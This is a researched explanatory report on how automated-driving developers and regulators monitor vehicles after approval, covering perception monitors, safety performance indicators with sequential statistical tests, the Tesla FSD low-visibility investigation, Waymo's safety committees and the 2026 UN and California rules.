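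These trials showed that the design can work, but not how often it fails, because the researchers tuned the system on the same kind of test that it then passed and reported no rates of missed obstacles or false stops. Aniculaesei and colleagues present the system as a monitor of the ODD, but it had no check for rain or road type. They also left out a component of the original design meant to recognise untested situations.

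Checking an image's sharpness does not test how the perception software interprets it. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a later project in which the same group addressed this gap. Their monitor compares two lists of objects near the car, one from a camera and one from lidar. It checks whether the objects match in class, distance, width and height, within set tolerances, and reports an inconsistency if an object has no counterpart.

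They tested it in three scenes with a stationary model car:

- A wooden pedestrian stood outside the zone that the monitor checks, where only the lidar detected it. The monitor correctly ignored the disagreement.
- The pedestrian stood inside the zone, and again only the lidar detected it. The monitor reported an inconsistency.
- Both sensors detected a traffic light inside the zone. The monitor reported that the lists agreed.

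The monitor did what its designers intended, but its error rate in traffic cannot be estimated from three still scenes. The monitor also cannot detect an error that both sensors make, because it treats two empty lists of detected objects as agreement. If each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss 1 in 10,000. If the lidar also misses half of the pedestrians that the camera misses, both miss 1 in 200. Some overlap is likely in this design, because both sensors fed the same type of object detector. Aslam and colleagues left the car's response to a disagreement for future work.

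### From lower speed to a full stop

Slowing down is the mildest response. It shortens the braking distance and gives the software more time to interpret the scene. When the parcel van meets a narrow stretch of road, it stops because its safe zone touches the sides. The remote operator can then select the limited mode, in which the van drives more slowly with a smaller safe zone and fits through. Aniculaesei and colleagues require human oversight in this mode because it also relaxes a safety check.

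If a lower speed is not enough, the car can avoid the places or manoeuvres that have become too risky. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018), Colwell and colleagues propose that the car keep a representation of its ODD in software and shrink it to match what the system can still do. They call the result the restricted operational domain. A car that has lost some capability can then continue wherever its remaining capabilities suffice, instead of stopping after every failure.

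For example, a car might lose the radar that detects fast traffic from the side. The software looks up which parts of the ODD depend on that radar and removes unprotected left turns across fast roads. It then checks whether the car is still within the remaining ODD. If so, it plans a new route, perhaps with three right turns in place of the left. If the car is already waiting to turn left, it needs another maneuver, such as going straight on.

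The proposal works only if the developer has already worked out what each capability is needed for. Ten components that can each be working or degraded have 1,024 possible combinations, too many to test one by one on the road. Adding up the restrictions for each component is a practical shortcut, but it fails when two minor problems make each other worse. For example, a slightly dirty camera may be acceptable by day and a clean one at night, but not a slightly dirty one at night. The restriction also starts only after the car's monitor detects the degradation, so missed or late detections leave the car driving without the restrictions it needs.

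Remote assistance can help when the sensors work but the car cannot interpret a scene. Staff look at the images and answer a question or suggest a path. They can do less about a failed sensor. In the parcel van scenario, the remote operator can see that leaves cover the front camera but has to ask the postman to remove them. Remote staff also need a connection and enough time, and cars have to wait if too many request help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

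The last response is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Stopping at the kerb is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but it requires working sensors and a free space. Aslam and colleagues point out that a car travelling at high speed on a motorway may have no safe state within immediate reach. The car should therefore start to pull over while its sensors still work well enough to guide it. If it waits for remote staff to reply and the fog thickens in the meantime, it may have to brake in a live lane.

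### Tying confidence to the causes of a hazard

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance calculate a degree of confidence that changes with the conditions, rather than setting a fixed limit. Under a fixed limit, 0.76 cm of rain an hour might be acceptable and 0.77 heavy, although the risk hardly differs. They begin with a hazard, in their example a parking car that fails to detect a hidden pedestrian. They then trace the events that could lead to a collision and link each event to measurable conditions. Detection depends on weather, light, sun angle, speed and the shape of the road, while braking depends on speed and whether the surface is wet, snowy or covered in gravel.

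They then convert this fault tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. The network also includes how well the training data covers the relevant scenarios, how well the software did in tests, and how uncertain the perception model is. They estimate this uncertainty by running the model several times on the same input, with randomly chosen parts switched off, and checking how much the answers vary. During the drive, the car feeds the conditions it observes into the network, which updates the probability that the perception software is working safely.

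A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the benefit. Suppose that detection is adequate in 95% of encounters in moderate rain and 80% in heavy rain. If the sensor readings imply a 70% chance of moderate rain and a 30% chance of heavy rain, the overall probability is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

A developer who requires 0.93 would have the car slow down, even though the rain is probably only moderate. The fault tree also shows what else might help. Better headlights, for example, improve detection but not braking on a wet surface.

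The accuracy of the result is limited by the probability tables, which experts fill in at first and can later refine with data. When an event needs two causes, the method multiplies their probabilities. This is correct only if the causes are independent, and some, such as fog and poor light, often occur together. The measure of data coverage is also crude, because it is just the share of training samples that show a relevant scenario. If 1% of the images show heavy rain, a set of a thousand images, ten of them rainy, gets the same score as a set of a million. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have built the method into a proof-of-concept tool, but this falls far short of showing that its confidence scores match the failure rates of real cars.

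### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Millions of Teslas already carry software that is supposed to detect when their cameras have poor visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance rather than an automated driving system (ADS), because the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its monitor therefore has to warn the driver in time, whereas an ADS would have to respond by itself.

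In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from this system to rely on cameras alone, and introduced software to detect degraded camera performance. On 17 October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It later counted nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software either did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no warning until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

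The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

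On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this is often the final step before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. NHTSA is concerned that the updated software fails in the same way as the original, but it has not reached a final finding. News reports up to early October 2026 mention neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

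In a letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks separately how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to decide whether to stay engaged, and to alert the driver. The agency also asks how long after the alert FSD switches itself off. These intervals matter because the driver's reaction time adds to them. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and start braking travels another 61 m in that time.

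A timely warning can still be too weak. Citing the American site Electrek, the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) that NHTSA is also looking into a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. According to the article, Tesla has until 12 August to respond.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the software drives in glare or fog, so they cannot calculate how often it fails from nine crashes. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which will help, but the totals will not show how much of that driving was in poor visibility. In its letter, NHTSA also asks which conditions the software cannot recognise at all. That answer may be the most useful one for a safety case, because a faster alert does not help in conditions that the monitor never detects.

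### Conditions that no sensor measures

The formal scheme of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance assigns every attribute a value at each time and place. A sensor can supply the values for rain and light. But suppose a police officer holds up a hand to stop a car, then walks away to talk to another driver. Whether the instruction still applies depends on the officer's intent and the law, but the camera shows only a person standing by the road with their back turned.

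The car has to infer from indirect signs whether an officer's instruction still applies. It can remember the instruction and watch whether the officer waves other vehicles through or leaves the scene. Each sign can mislead. For example, the driver ahead may have permission that the car lacks. A timer is simpler, but no single duration suits both a short pause for an ambulance and a road closed for the evening.

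The stakes make a guess hard to justify. Let P be the probability that the instruction still applies, and suppose that driving on in breach of it is 50 times as harmful as waiting unnecessarily. The car should go only if

50 × P < 1 × (1 − P)

which means that P must be below about 2%. A car that sees only the officer's back will rarely be that certain, so it should ask remote staff. They may have no better view, but they can speak to the officer if the car has a loudspeaker and a microphone, or call the police. Waiting does not stay harmless either. If the car is blocking an ambulance, the cost of waiting rises with every second, and the 50 in the calculation no longer holds.

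A software designer can at least give the monitor a value for "unknown". If the monitor records only "instruction" or "no instruction", then when the car cannot interpret an officer's signals, it will act as if the officer had given no instruction. With a third value, the car can slow down and request help, and the operator can count how often this happens.

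## Fleet indicators tied to the assumptions of the safety case

A count of unreadable hand signals is of little use until developers decide how many are too many and which part of the safety case a high count would undermine. The standard UL 4600 has them decide both by tying measurements to claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Philip Koopman and Aaron Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, Koopman and Kane treat the claim as false, and developers have to find out what they overlooked in the safety case.

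Most of the numbers a developer collects don't meet this definition. Smooth cornering matters to passengers but may have nothing to do with crashes. A camera that misses 1% of pedestrians has a safety-related error rate, but that rate becomes an SPI only when someone states how reliably the camera must detect pedestrians, given the car's other sensors.

An SPI also differs from a runtime monitor because data from a single car often can't show that anything is wrong. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million km. A car that has such an incident may have had the one the safety case allows. Only the history of the whole fleet can show whether such incidents are too frequent.

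### From a claim to a person who can act on it

The ban on right turns on red is a useful test because no image detector would pick it up. Suppose a city introduces the ban at some junctions, and 2,000 times a day a vehicle from a fleet reaches a red light at one of them on a route that turns right. The figures in this example are invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cars do not turn right on red where the city bans it |
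| Assumption | The stored map shows every ban |
| Indicator | Illegal turns per encounter, from a nightly comparison of driving logs with the city's register of signs |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 encounters |
| Response | Every car waits for green before turning right, anywhere in the city, until the map is correct |
| Person responsible | The safety manager on duty, who can order the response alone |

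The threshold must be based on how much harm the safety case accepts. If 1 illegal turn in 1,000 ends in a collision, a rate of 1 illegal turn in 10,000 encounters means one collision per 10 million encounters, or about one every 14 years for this fleet. A developer who considers that too many needs a lower threshold.

Waiting for green is an unusually mild response. It delays passengers by a minute and removes the hazard completely, so the manager can order it on weak evidence. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list responses ranging from lower speeds to closed areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They argue that how quickly the operator must respond depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has risen. If the map lacks a turn ban at one busy junction and the cars make ten illegal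 turns there each day, 70 could occur before a weekly review leads anyone to act.

### Warnings that come before a crash

Crashes are lagging indicators because they reveal a weakness only after it has caused harm. Leading indicators are events that tend to precede harm. In the example, these include an illegal turn and a near miss with a pedestrian who is crossing on a green signal. A map mismatch, in which the camera reads a sign that the map lacks, is an even earlier warning because it can occur before any car has turned illegally.

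Ratiu and colleagues point out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. A good reason for this is the time needed to confirm a low collision rate. To show with 95% confidence that the fleet has at most one collision per 10 million encounters, the operator would need about 30 million encounters without a collision, which would take 41 years at 2,000 a day. At the same rate, the operator could support the limit of 1 illegal turn in 10,000 within 15 days.

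This speed requires an extra assumption, because the limit on illegal turns protects people only if the assumed link between turns and collisions is right. UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm that later occurs. If 400 illegal turns led to two collisions, the ratio would look closer to 1 in 200 than the assumed 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 200 the threshold would be five times too high.

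Some leading indicators can get worse when safety improves. If an operator counted hard braking as a sign of near misses, then released software that reduced risk by braking harder and earlier for pedestrians, the count would rise. Rule violations are easier to interpret, because their definition doesn't depend on how the car reacts.

### Revising the safety case in service

ISO 21448 requires field monitoring during the operation phase, and safety performance indicators (SPIs) can provide the specific quantities this monitoring needs. For example, a map mismatch could prompt the developer to re-evaluate the assumption that the map shows every ban.

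Tying fleet indicators to the assumptions of a safety case requires people to keep using the safety case after approval. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers have traditionally written the safety case by hand, often as a last step, and sometimes use its diagrams only to record decisions they have already made. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which engineers keep revising throughout the system's life. Ratiu and colleagues credit them with the term but object that this early work did not explain how to define the monitors, link a violation to the argument or respond to it, a gap that safety performance indicators (SPIs) partly fill.

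*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) aims to make revisions to the safety case more exact. It proposes a single process that connects mathematical proofs made during design, monitoring during operation and updates to the safety case. If monitoring contradicts an assumption behind a proof, engineers can trace which claims depended on it.

It is harder to decide how much one result should change confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that in a purely qualitative safety case, an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged, so a year without violations does not raise confidence until experts review it. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A long period without violations can turn uncertainty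 into belief, and a violation can add some disbelief without immediately refuting the claim.

*CUBICS* (2026) makes the related criticism that most runtime monitors report only whether a constraint holds, not the probability of failure. It adds that a system may be unable to identify its context. If a car can't distinguish heavy rain from moderate rain, the operator doesn't know under which condition to record a failure.

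### How much a short record can prove

An SPI that counts rare events will sometimes cross its threshold by luck, and will sometimes stay below it although the claim is false. If events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per encounter, the number k in n encounters follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

If no events have been recorded, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which the chance of recording none would be 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/n, which is the ISO annex's rule for test mileage, solved for the rate instead of the mileage. Each recorded event raises the bound, so more driving is needed to bring it below a given rate.

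| Illegal turns observed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Encounters needed to support 1 in 10,000 | Days at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 32 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 91,500 | 46 |

Suppose the fleet makes four illegal turns in its first 30,000 encounters. The observed rate is 1.3 in 10,000, which is above the threshold. But the 95% lower and upper bounds are about 0.5 and 3.1 in 10,000, so the operator has not yet shown whether the claim is true or false.

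When the threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds, the right response depends on who bears the burden of proof. If an operator restricts its cars only once the lower bound passes the threshold, they may run for weeks at two or three times the accepted rate. If it must restrict them whenever the upper bound passes the threshold, a single unlucky day may force it to restrict a safe fleet. The second, stricter rule better suits an approval that depends on continued evidence, at least where the restriction is as minor as waiting for a green light. Where the restriction would close half a city to the fleet, a middle course, such as reviewing the logs more closely, may be reasonable for a few days.

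The same uncertainty affects a comparison before and after a repair. Suppose a fleet made 12 illegal turns in 60,000 encounters before a map update and 3 in 30,000 after it. The count fell by three quarters, but the number of encounters halved, so the rate only halved. If the update had no effect, each of the 15 illegal turns had a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, which contains a third of the encounters. The probability of three or fewer in that period would then be about 21%, so the update may well have done nothing. If there had been no illegal turns after the update, the corresponding probability would be about 0.8%, which is much stronger evidence that the update worked.

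In a before-and-after comparison, better weather or lighter traffic can also make a repair look more effective than it was. The operator can avoid much of this bias by running the old and new versions in the same city during the same weeks, if the old version is safe enough to keep on the road.

### Why checking every week raises false alarms

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, but an operator runs it repeatedly. If the operator tests each week's data separately at that level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

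Pooling the data from all weeks is of limited help. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated up to 1,000 tosses of a biased coin and calculated an ordinary lower bound on its chance of heads, with a permitted error of 10%. When they checked the bound once, it was wrong about as often as permitted. When they kept checking as the tosses came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose above 10%.

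One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. If the total is 5% and each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets only 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds corrected this way stopped narrowing as data accumulated. Reducing the allowance more slowly worked better but still wasted information, because it didn't account for how much successive checks have in common.

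A sequential test allows any number of looks from the start. For the illegal turns, the operator could keep a score that compares a rate of 3 in 10,000 with the accepted rate of 1 in 10,000:

score = 3^k × e^(−2n/10,000)

The score starts at 1. Each illegal turn triples it, and each encounter lowers it slightly. If the true rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, the score behaves like the money of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 coin into 20, however long the game lasts. So if the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea of testing by betting to monitor machine learning models.

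Five illegal turns in the first 10,000 encounters produce a score of 33 and trigger an alarm, while four produce a score of only 11. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000 from the start, the alarm comes after an average of roughly 23,000 encounters, or 12 days.

The score's weakness is that earlier good driving delays the alarm. If the fleet first drives for a month at exactly the accepted rate, with 6 illegal turns in 60,000 encounters, the score falls to about 0.004. If the rate then triples, the alarm takes around 32 days instead of 12, because the score has to rise from that lower value.

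Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this. The operator starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test reaches the alarm level. This weakens the guarantee, which now limits how often false alarms occur on average instead of the chance of ever raising one. With a new test each day and an alarm level of 20, false alarms could come every 20 days on average. To keep the average to at most one a year, the operator would have to raise the level to 365, and detection would then take about 23 days.

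### Tracking errors instead of novelty

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for machine learning models that addresses the main objection to image detectors. However strange the inputs look, it flags a shift only if the model makes more mistakes. The test has four steps and needs a loss, which is a bounded measure of error such as 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one.

1. Before release, run the model on labelled examples and calculate an upper bound U on its average loss.
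2. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in loss that is still acceptable.
3. In service, obtain the correct answer for each new example, or for a sample of them, and update a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss so far. This bound must hold at all times t at once.
4. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured loss. With that margin, a sign reader that misread 4% of images before release would have a U of 6.5%. If the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm comes when the operator can be confident that the error rate in service exceeds 11.5%.

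One experiment applied the test to a network that reads handwritten digits, with blur, zigzag lines or a geometric distortion added to the images. The geometric distortion looks the least harmful to a person, but it was the only change that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. Another experiment added three levels of fog to small photographs. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest fog consistently made the sets omit the correct label too often.

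These are toy images, and the error rates are far too high for a driving safety case. A margin of 2.5 percentage points is 250 times the threshold of 1 in 10,000 for illegal turns. The test therefore suits frequent errors in one component, such as missed signs, better than rare failures of the whole car. A score designed for counts would work better for those rare failures.

Averaging over the whole period also hides recent changes. If the error rate is 1% for 100 days and then jumps to 3%, the average since the start does not pass 2% for another 100 days, even with perfect data. Larger jumps show up sooner. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that, for a related method, the expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

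### When correct answers are scarce

The test needs correct answers, which people have to supply by watching recordings. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They calibrate it on labelled data to separate serious errors from small ones, then use its predictions in place of real errors during deployment. They acknowledge that without labels it is hard to tell how reliable the alarm remains after conditions shift.

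The method would probably fail completely for the ban on right turns. The second model was trained to recognize mistakes under the old rule, so it would classify an illegal turn as correct with the same confidence as the car.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates an error rate by combining many automatic labels with a few human ones. It takes the error rate from the automatic labels and adds a correction based on examples that people have checked. In a hypothetical case, an automatic labeller finds errors in 0.9% of 10,000 recorded turns. People check another 500 turns and find errors in 1.4% of them, while the labeller finds errors in 1.0% of the same 500. The estimate is 0.9 + (1.4 − 1.0) = 1.3%. This estimate is right on average even if the labeller is poor, but it is then no more precise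 than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on small photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step the monitor received one image with a correct label and 15 without. The average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, slightly earlier than a test that used only the human labels, which raised it at about step 800. A label-free test raised no alarm in the period studied. The researchers permitted a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a fleet operator who wanted 5% would have to wait longer with any of these methods.

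### Clusters, missing exposure and new software

All these calculations assume that one event doesn't make the next more likely. A fleet can easily break this assumption because its cars share a map. If the map is missing one turn ban, cars can make five illegal turns at the same junction in a morning, which would multiply the score by 243 for a single fault. Grouped events can also make an empty record seem safer than it is, which is a more dangerous error. If illegal turns always came in groups of five, an empty record of n encounters would limit the rate of groups to 3/n, but the rate of turns only to 15/n. Operators can count separate causes as well as events, but they have to investigate each event to identify its cause.

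Exposure is often harder to count than failures. If the contractor at a building site puts up a temporary sign and nobody enters it in the city's register, the nightly comparison misses both the encounter and the illegal turn. The indicator then shows no violations at the junctions where the assumption is false. Staff could watch a random sample of right turns to estimate how many bans the register lacks. Exposure also changes with the season, so a month with no violations may have had hardly any encounters, as with school buses during the holidays.

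Software updates limit how long a record stays relevant. At 2,000 encounters a day, a version that is on the road for two weeks collects 28,000, just short of the 30,000 it needs even with no violations. An operator that releases every two weeks could therefore never support the claim for any single version without arguing that the update did not affect right turns and that the earlier record still counts. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration that produced it and to consider, with each update, whether the indicators also need to change. The link lets an operator exclude old data but doesn't show which old data remain valid.

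### Who decides at Waymo

A threshold has no effect unless somebody has the authority to act when the fleet crosses it. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan for this in an update strategy, which sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the cause. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has described how it divides such decisions among several bodies.

Before new software goes to the whole fleet, staff from across Waymo compare its performance with targets they set in advance for each test method (Victor, 2021). They make a recommendation to the Safety Board before final approval, and monitoring in service begins after release. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) classifies the acceptance criteria for hazardous driving by, among other things, the potential severity of the outcome and the car's role in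 the conflict. By 2025 the company was using twelve criteria. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents the approval as a judgement about the remaining risk, and Waymo (2025) concedes that the industry has no consensus on how to make that judgement.

A separate process deals with problems on the road. The Field Safety Program collects concerns from employees, riders and the public, and the Safety Board helps resolve safety issues (Waymo, 2020). *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a field safety committee that can respond before a permanent repair exists. If the maker of the base vehicle announces a recall, for example, the committee decides whether to restrict operation until the maker provides a remedy.

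The division makes sense because the decisions take different amounts of time. In the right-turn example, a field safety committee could order every car that afternoon to wait for green, while the corrected software went through the full release review. The division also lets the company keep the restriction until people have compared the new version with its targets.

These are Waymo's own accounts, so they establish who is supposed to decide but not how strictly or quickly the committees act. The company also loses revenue from every restriction it imposes on itself. Targets set in advance offer some protection against this incentive, because staff who want to keep the cars running would have to change a written number instead of arguing that recent violations don't matter. To check how the committees act, a regulator would need the thresholds, the counts and the dates of the decisions.

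### Counting surprises

An operator can write an indicator for illegal turns only after somebody has thought of them. Ratiu and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, writing that in an open and changing world, perhaps no set of SPIs can detect enough of the ways a safety case can become invalid. A claim can also be false while its indicator stays below the threshold, and a large safety case has too many claims for each one to have an indicator.

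An indicator for a claim doesn't need a list of causes. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that measuring whether a claim holds can reveal an edge case that nobody had considered. For example, if the articulated bus that a robotaxi drove into had been standing still, an operator that counts every collision with a stationary vehicle would have noticed the crash, even if it had never considered how such buses pivot. An indicator for a broader claim can catch more unforeseen causes, but it gives a later warning and explains less.

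Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators about the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One detects losses that occur when no indicator for a lower-level claim has crossed its threshold, such as, in the example, a collision during a right turn while map mismatches and illegal turns were both within limits. Another detects new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones of the same kind, in which case the operator needs an immediate stopgap. A third detects restrictions that fail to stop the violations, and the operator responds by tightening the restriction or even grounding the fleet.

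Engineers can also use the count of surprises to make a rough forecast. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as the share of past events whose kind has occurred exactly once. If engineers trace 40 incidents to their causes and 9 of those causes appear only once, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is about 9 in 40. If this share falls over the months, it suggests that new causes are becoming rarer, at least under current conditions. A sudden rise would be a sign of distribution shift, even if the total number of incidents stayed the same.

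With this method, an operator can count a surprise only after it happens, and the first may be fatal. Somebody must also recognise the event as a failure. An operator that tracked only collisions would have counted none of the blocked fire engines in San Francisco. To count them, the operator needed both a way to receive reports from emergency crews and a safety-case claim about obstructing other people.

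## What the law requires after approval, and who can restrict a fleet

A company that sets its own thresholds can loosen them. The law must therefore specify what the company has to disclose after approval and who can restrict its cars when the company wants to keep them running.

In Europe and Japan, an authority approves a vehicle design before anyone sells it, a system called type approval. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator steps in later if a vehicle proves unsafe. California also requires a company to get a permit before it offers driverless cars on public roads.

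### One technical core under two treaties

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, voted for two texts on automated driving systems (ADSs): UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. The two have largely the same technical content but different legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. A GTR, made under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, is a template that each country can choose whether to turn into national law.

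Both texts require the manufacturer to show that its ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the processes it uses to find and control risks from design to daily operation. It must also write a safety case, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists simulation, track tests and real-world driving as the sources of evidence for the GTR. After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their safety.

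The manufacturer must show that the ADS has a safe fallback and can perform the whole driving task, but only within a defined operational design domain (ODD). The requirements after a car leaves the ODD are less settled. A British paper of September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, raises open questions about when a feature should be deactivated after such an exit and what the car should record. The recording question directly affects monitoring, because an operator can't count ODD exits that its cars don't log.

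The January 2026 draft obliged manufacturers to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate guidance document is meant to make this duty workable. GlobalAutoRegs describes its May 2026 draft as containing report templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence, but no new obligations. The working party that drafted both regulations sent a later version, dated 13 November 2026, to the forum's session of 16 to 20 November. These thresholds determine which events reach the authority, but not how many of them should lead to a restriction.

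Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. This approach suits a technology whose hazards nobody can list in advance, but it depends heavily on whether the authority has staff who can find flaws in a long safety case.

When the case no longer holds, the authority that granted the approval has the main responsibility. UN vehicle regulations ordinarily let that authority withdraw an approval if the vehicles stop meeting the requirements. During the drafting of No. 185, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere, and the British representative answered that it applied only to the granting authority. Under the 1958 Agreement, a country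 that finds a non-conforming vehicle informs the authority that approved it, which must then ensure that the manufacturer corrects the fault.

This arrangement could be slow to respond to distribution shift, which is often local. The effects of a change in Swiss road markings would appear first in Switzerland, but the authority with the safety case might be in another country. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, so it would have to act through another country's approval authority or its own traffic law.

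### Voted in June 2026, binding in 2027 at the earliest

Regulation No. 185 was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) sent the treaty's members formal notice of it on 30 July. It will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months of the notice, by 30 January 2027. A country that objects would not be bound even if the regulation were adopted, and a country that agrees to the text can give notice that it will not apply it yet. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the new regulation was expected to enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for No. 185.

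The suppliers' association CLEPA was more accurate in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), where it expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027.

GTR No. 26 needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers by itself either. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member of the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text. If a member decides it can't, it tells the forum why. China told the working party that it was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

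The drafters are working on a second phase. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments on safety management and in-service monitoring, and Japan asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. In its paper, Japan warns that finding the root cause of an accident in such a system can be difficult. An authority would have the same difficulty determining whether a weakness has been eliminated.

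### What a company must show to get a California permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may deploy autonomous vehicles in the state. The rules approved in April 2026 set out the conditions in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. An applicant has to provide a "comprehensive description" of its safety case, together with a description of the evidence on five subjects:

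- functional safety, which deals with faults
- safety of the intended function, which is the territory of ISO 21448
- safety of the artificial intelligence
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the submission, but the submission only describes the safety case and the evidence, so it gives reviewers less information than the full safety case and data would. How much the DMV can check will depend on what else it requests, and the rules allow it to request any further information it considers necessary.

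The applicant must also have driven at least 50,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD, or 500,000 under each of two testing permits for heavy trucks. These figures are entry requirements and prove little about rare failures. By the ISO annex's rule, driving 50,000 miles without a given failure supports the claim that it occurs at most once per 16,700 miles. To support its claim of one failure per 5 million miles, the invented fleet from the first section would need 15 million miles without a failure, 300 times the 50,000-mile minimum.

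The company must certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" the operational design domain (ODD) it has identified. It must name the weather, traffic and road features that its cars cannot handle reliably, and explain how they recognise bad weather that requires them to stop. It must also describe what a car does if it ends up outside the ODD anyway, for example because fog arrives halfway through a trip.

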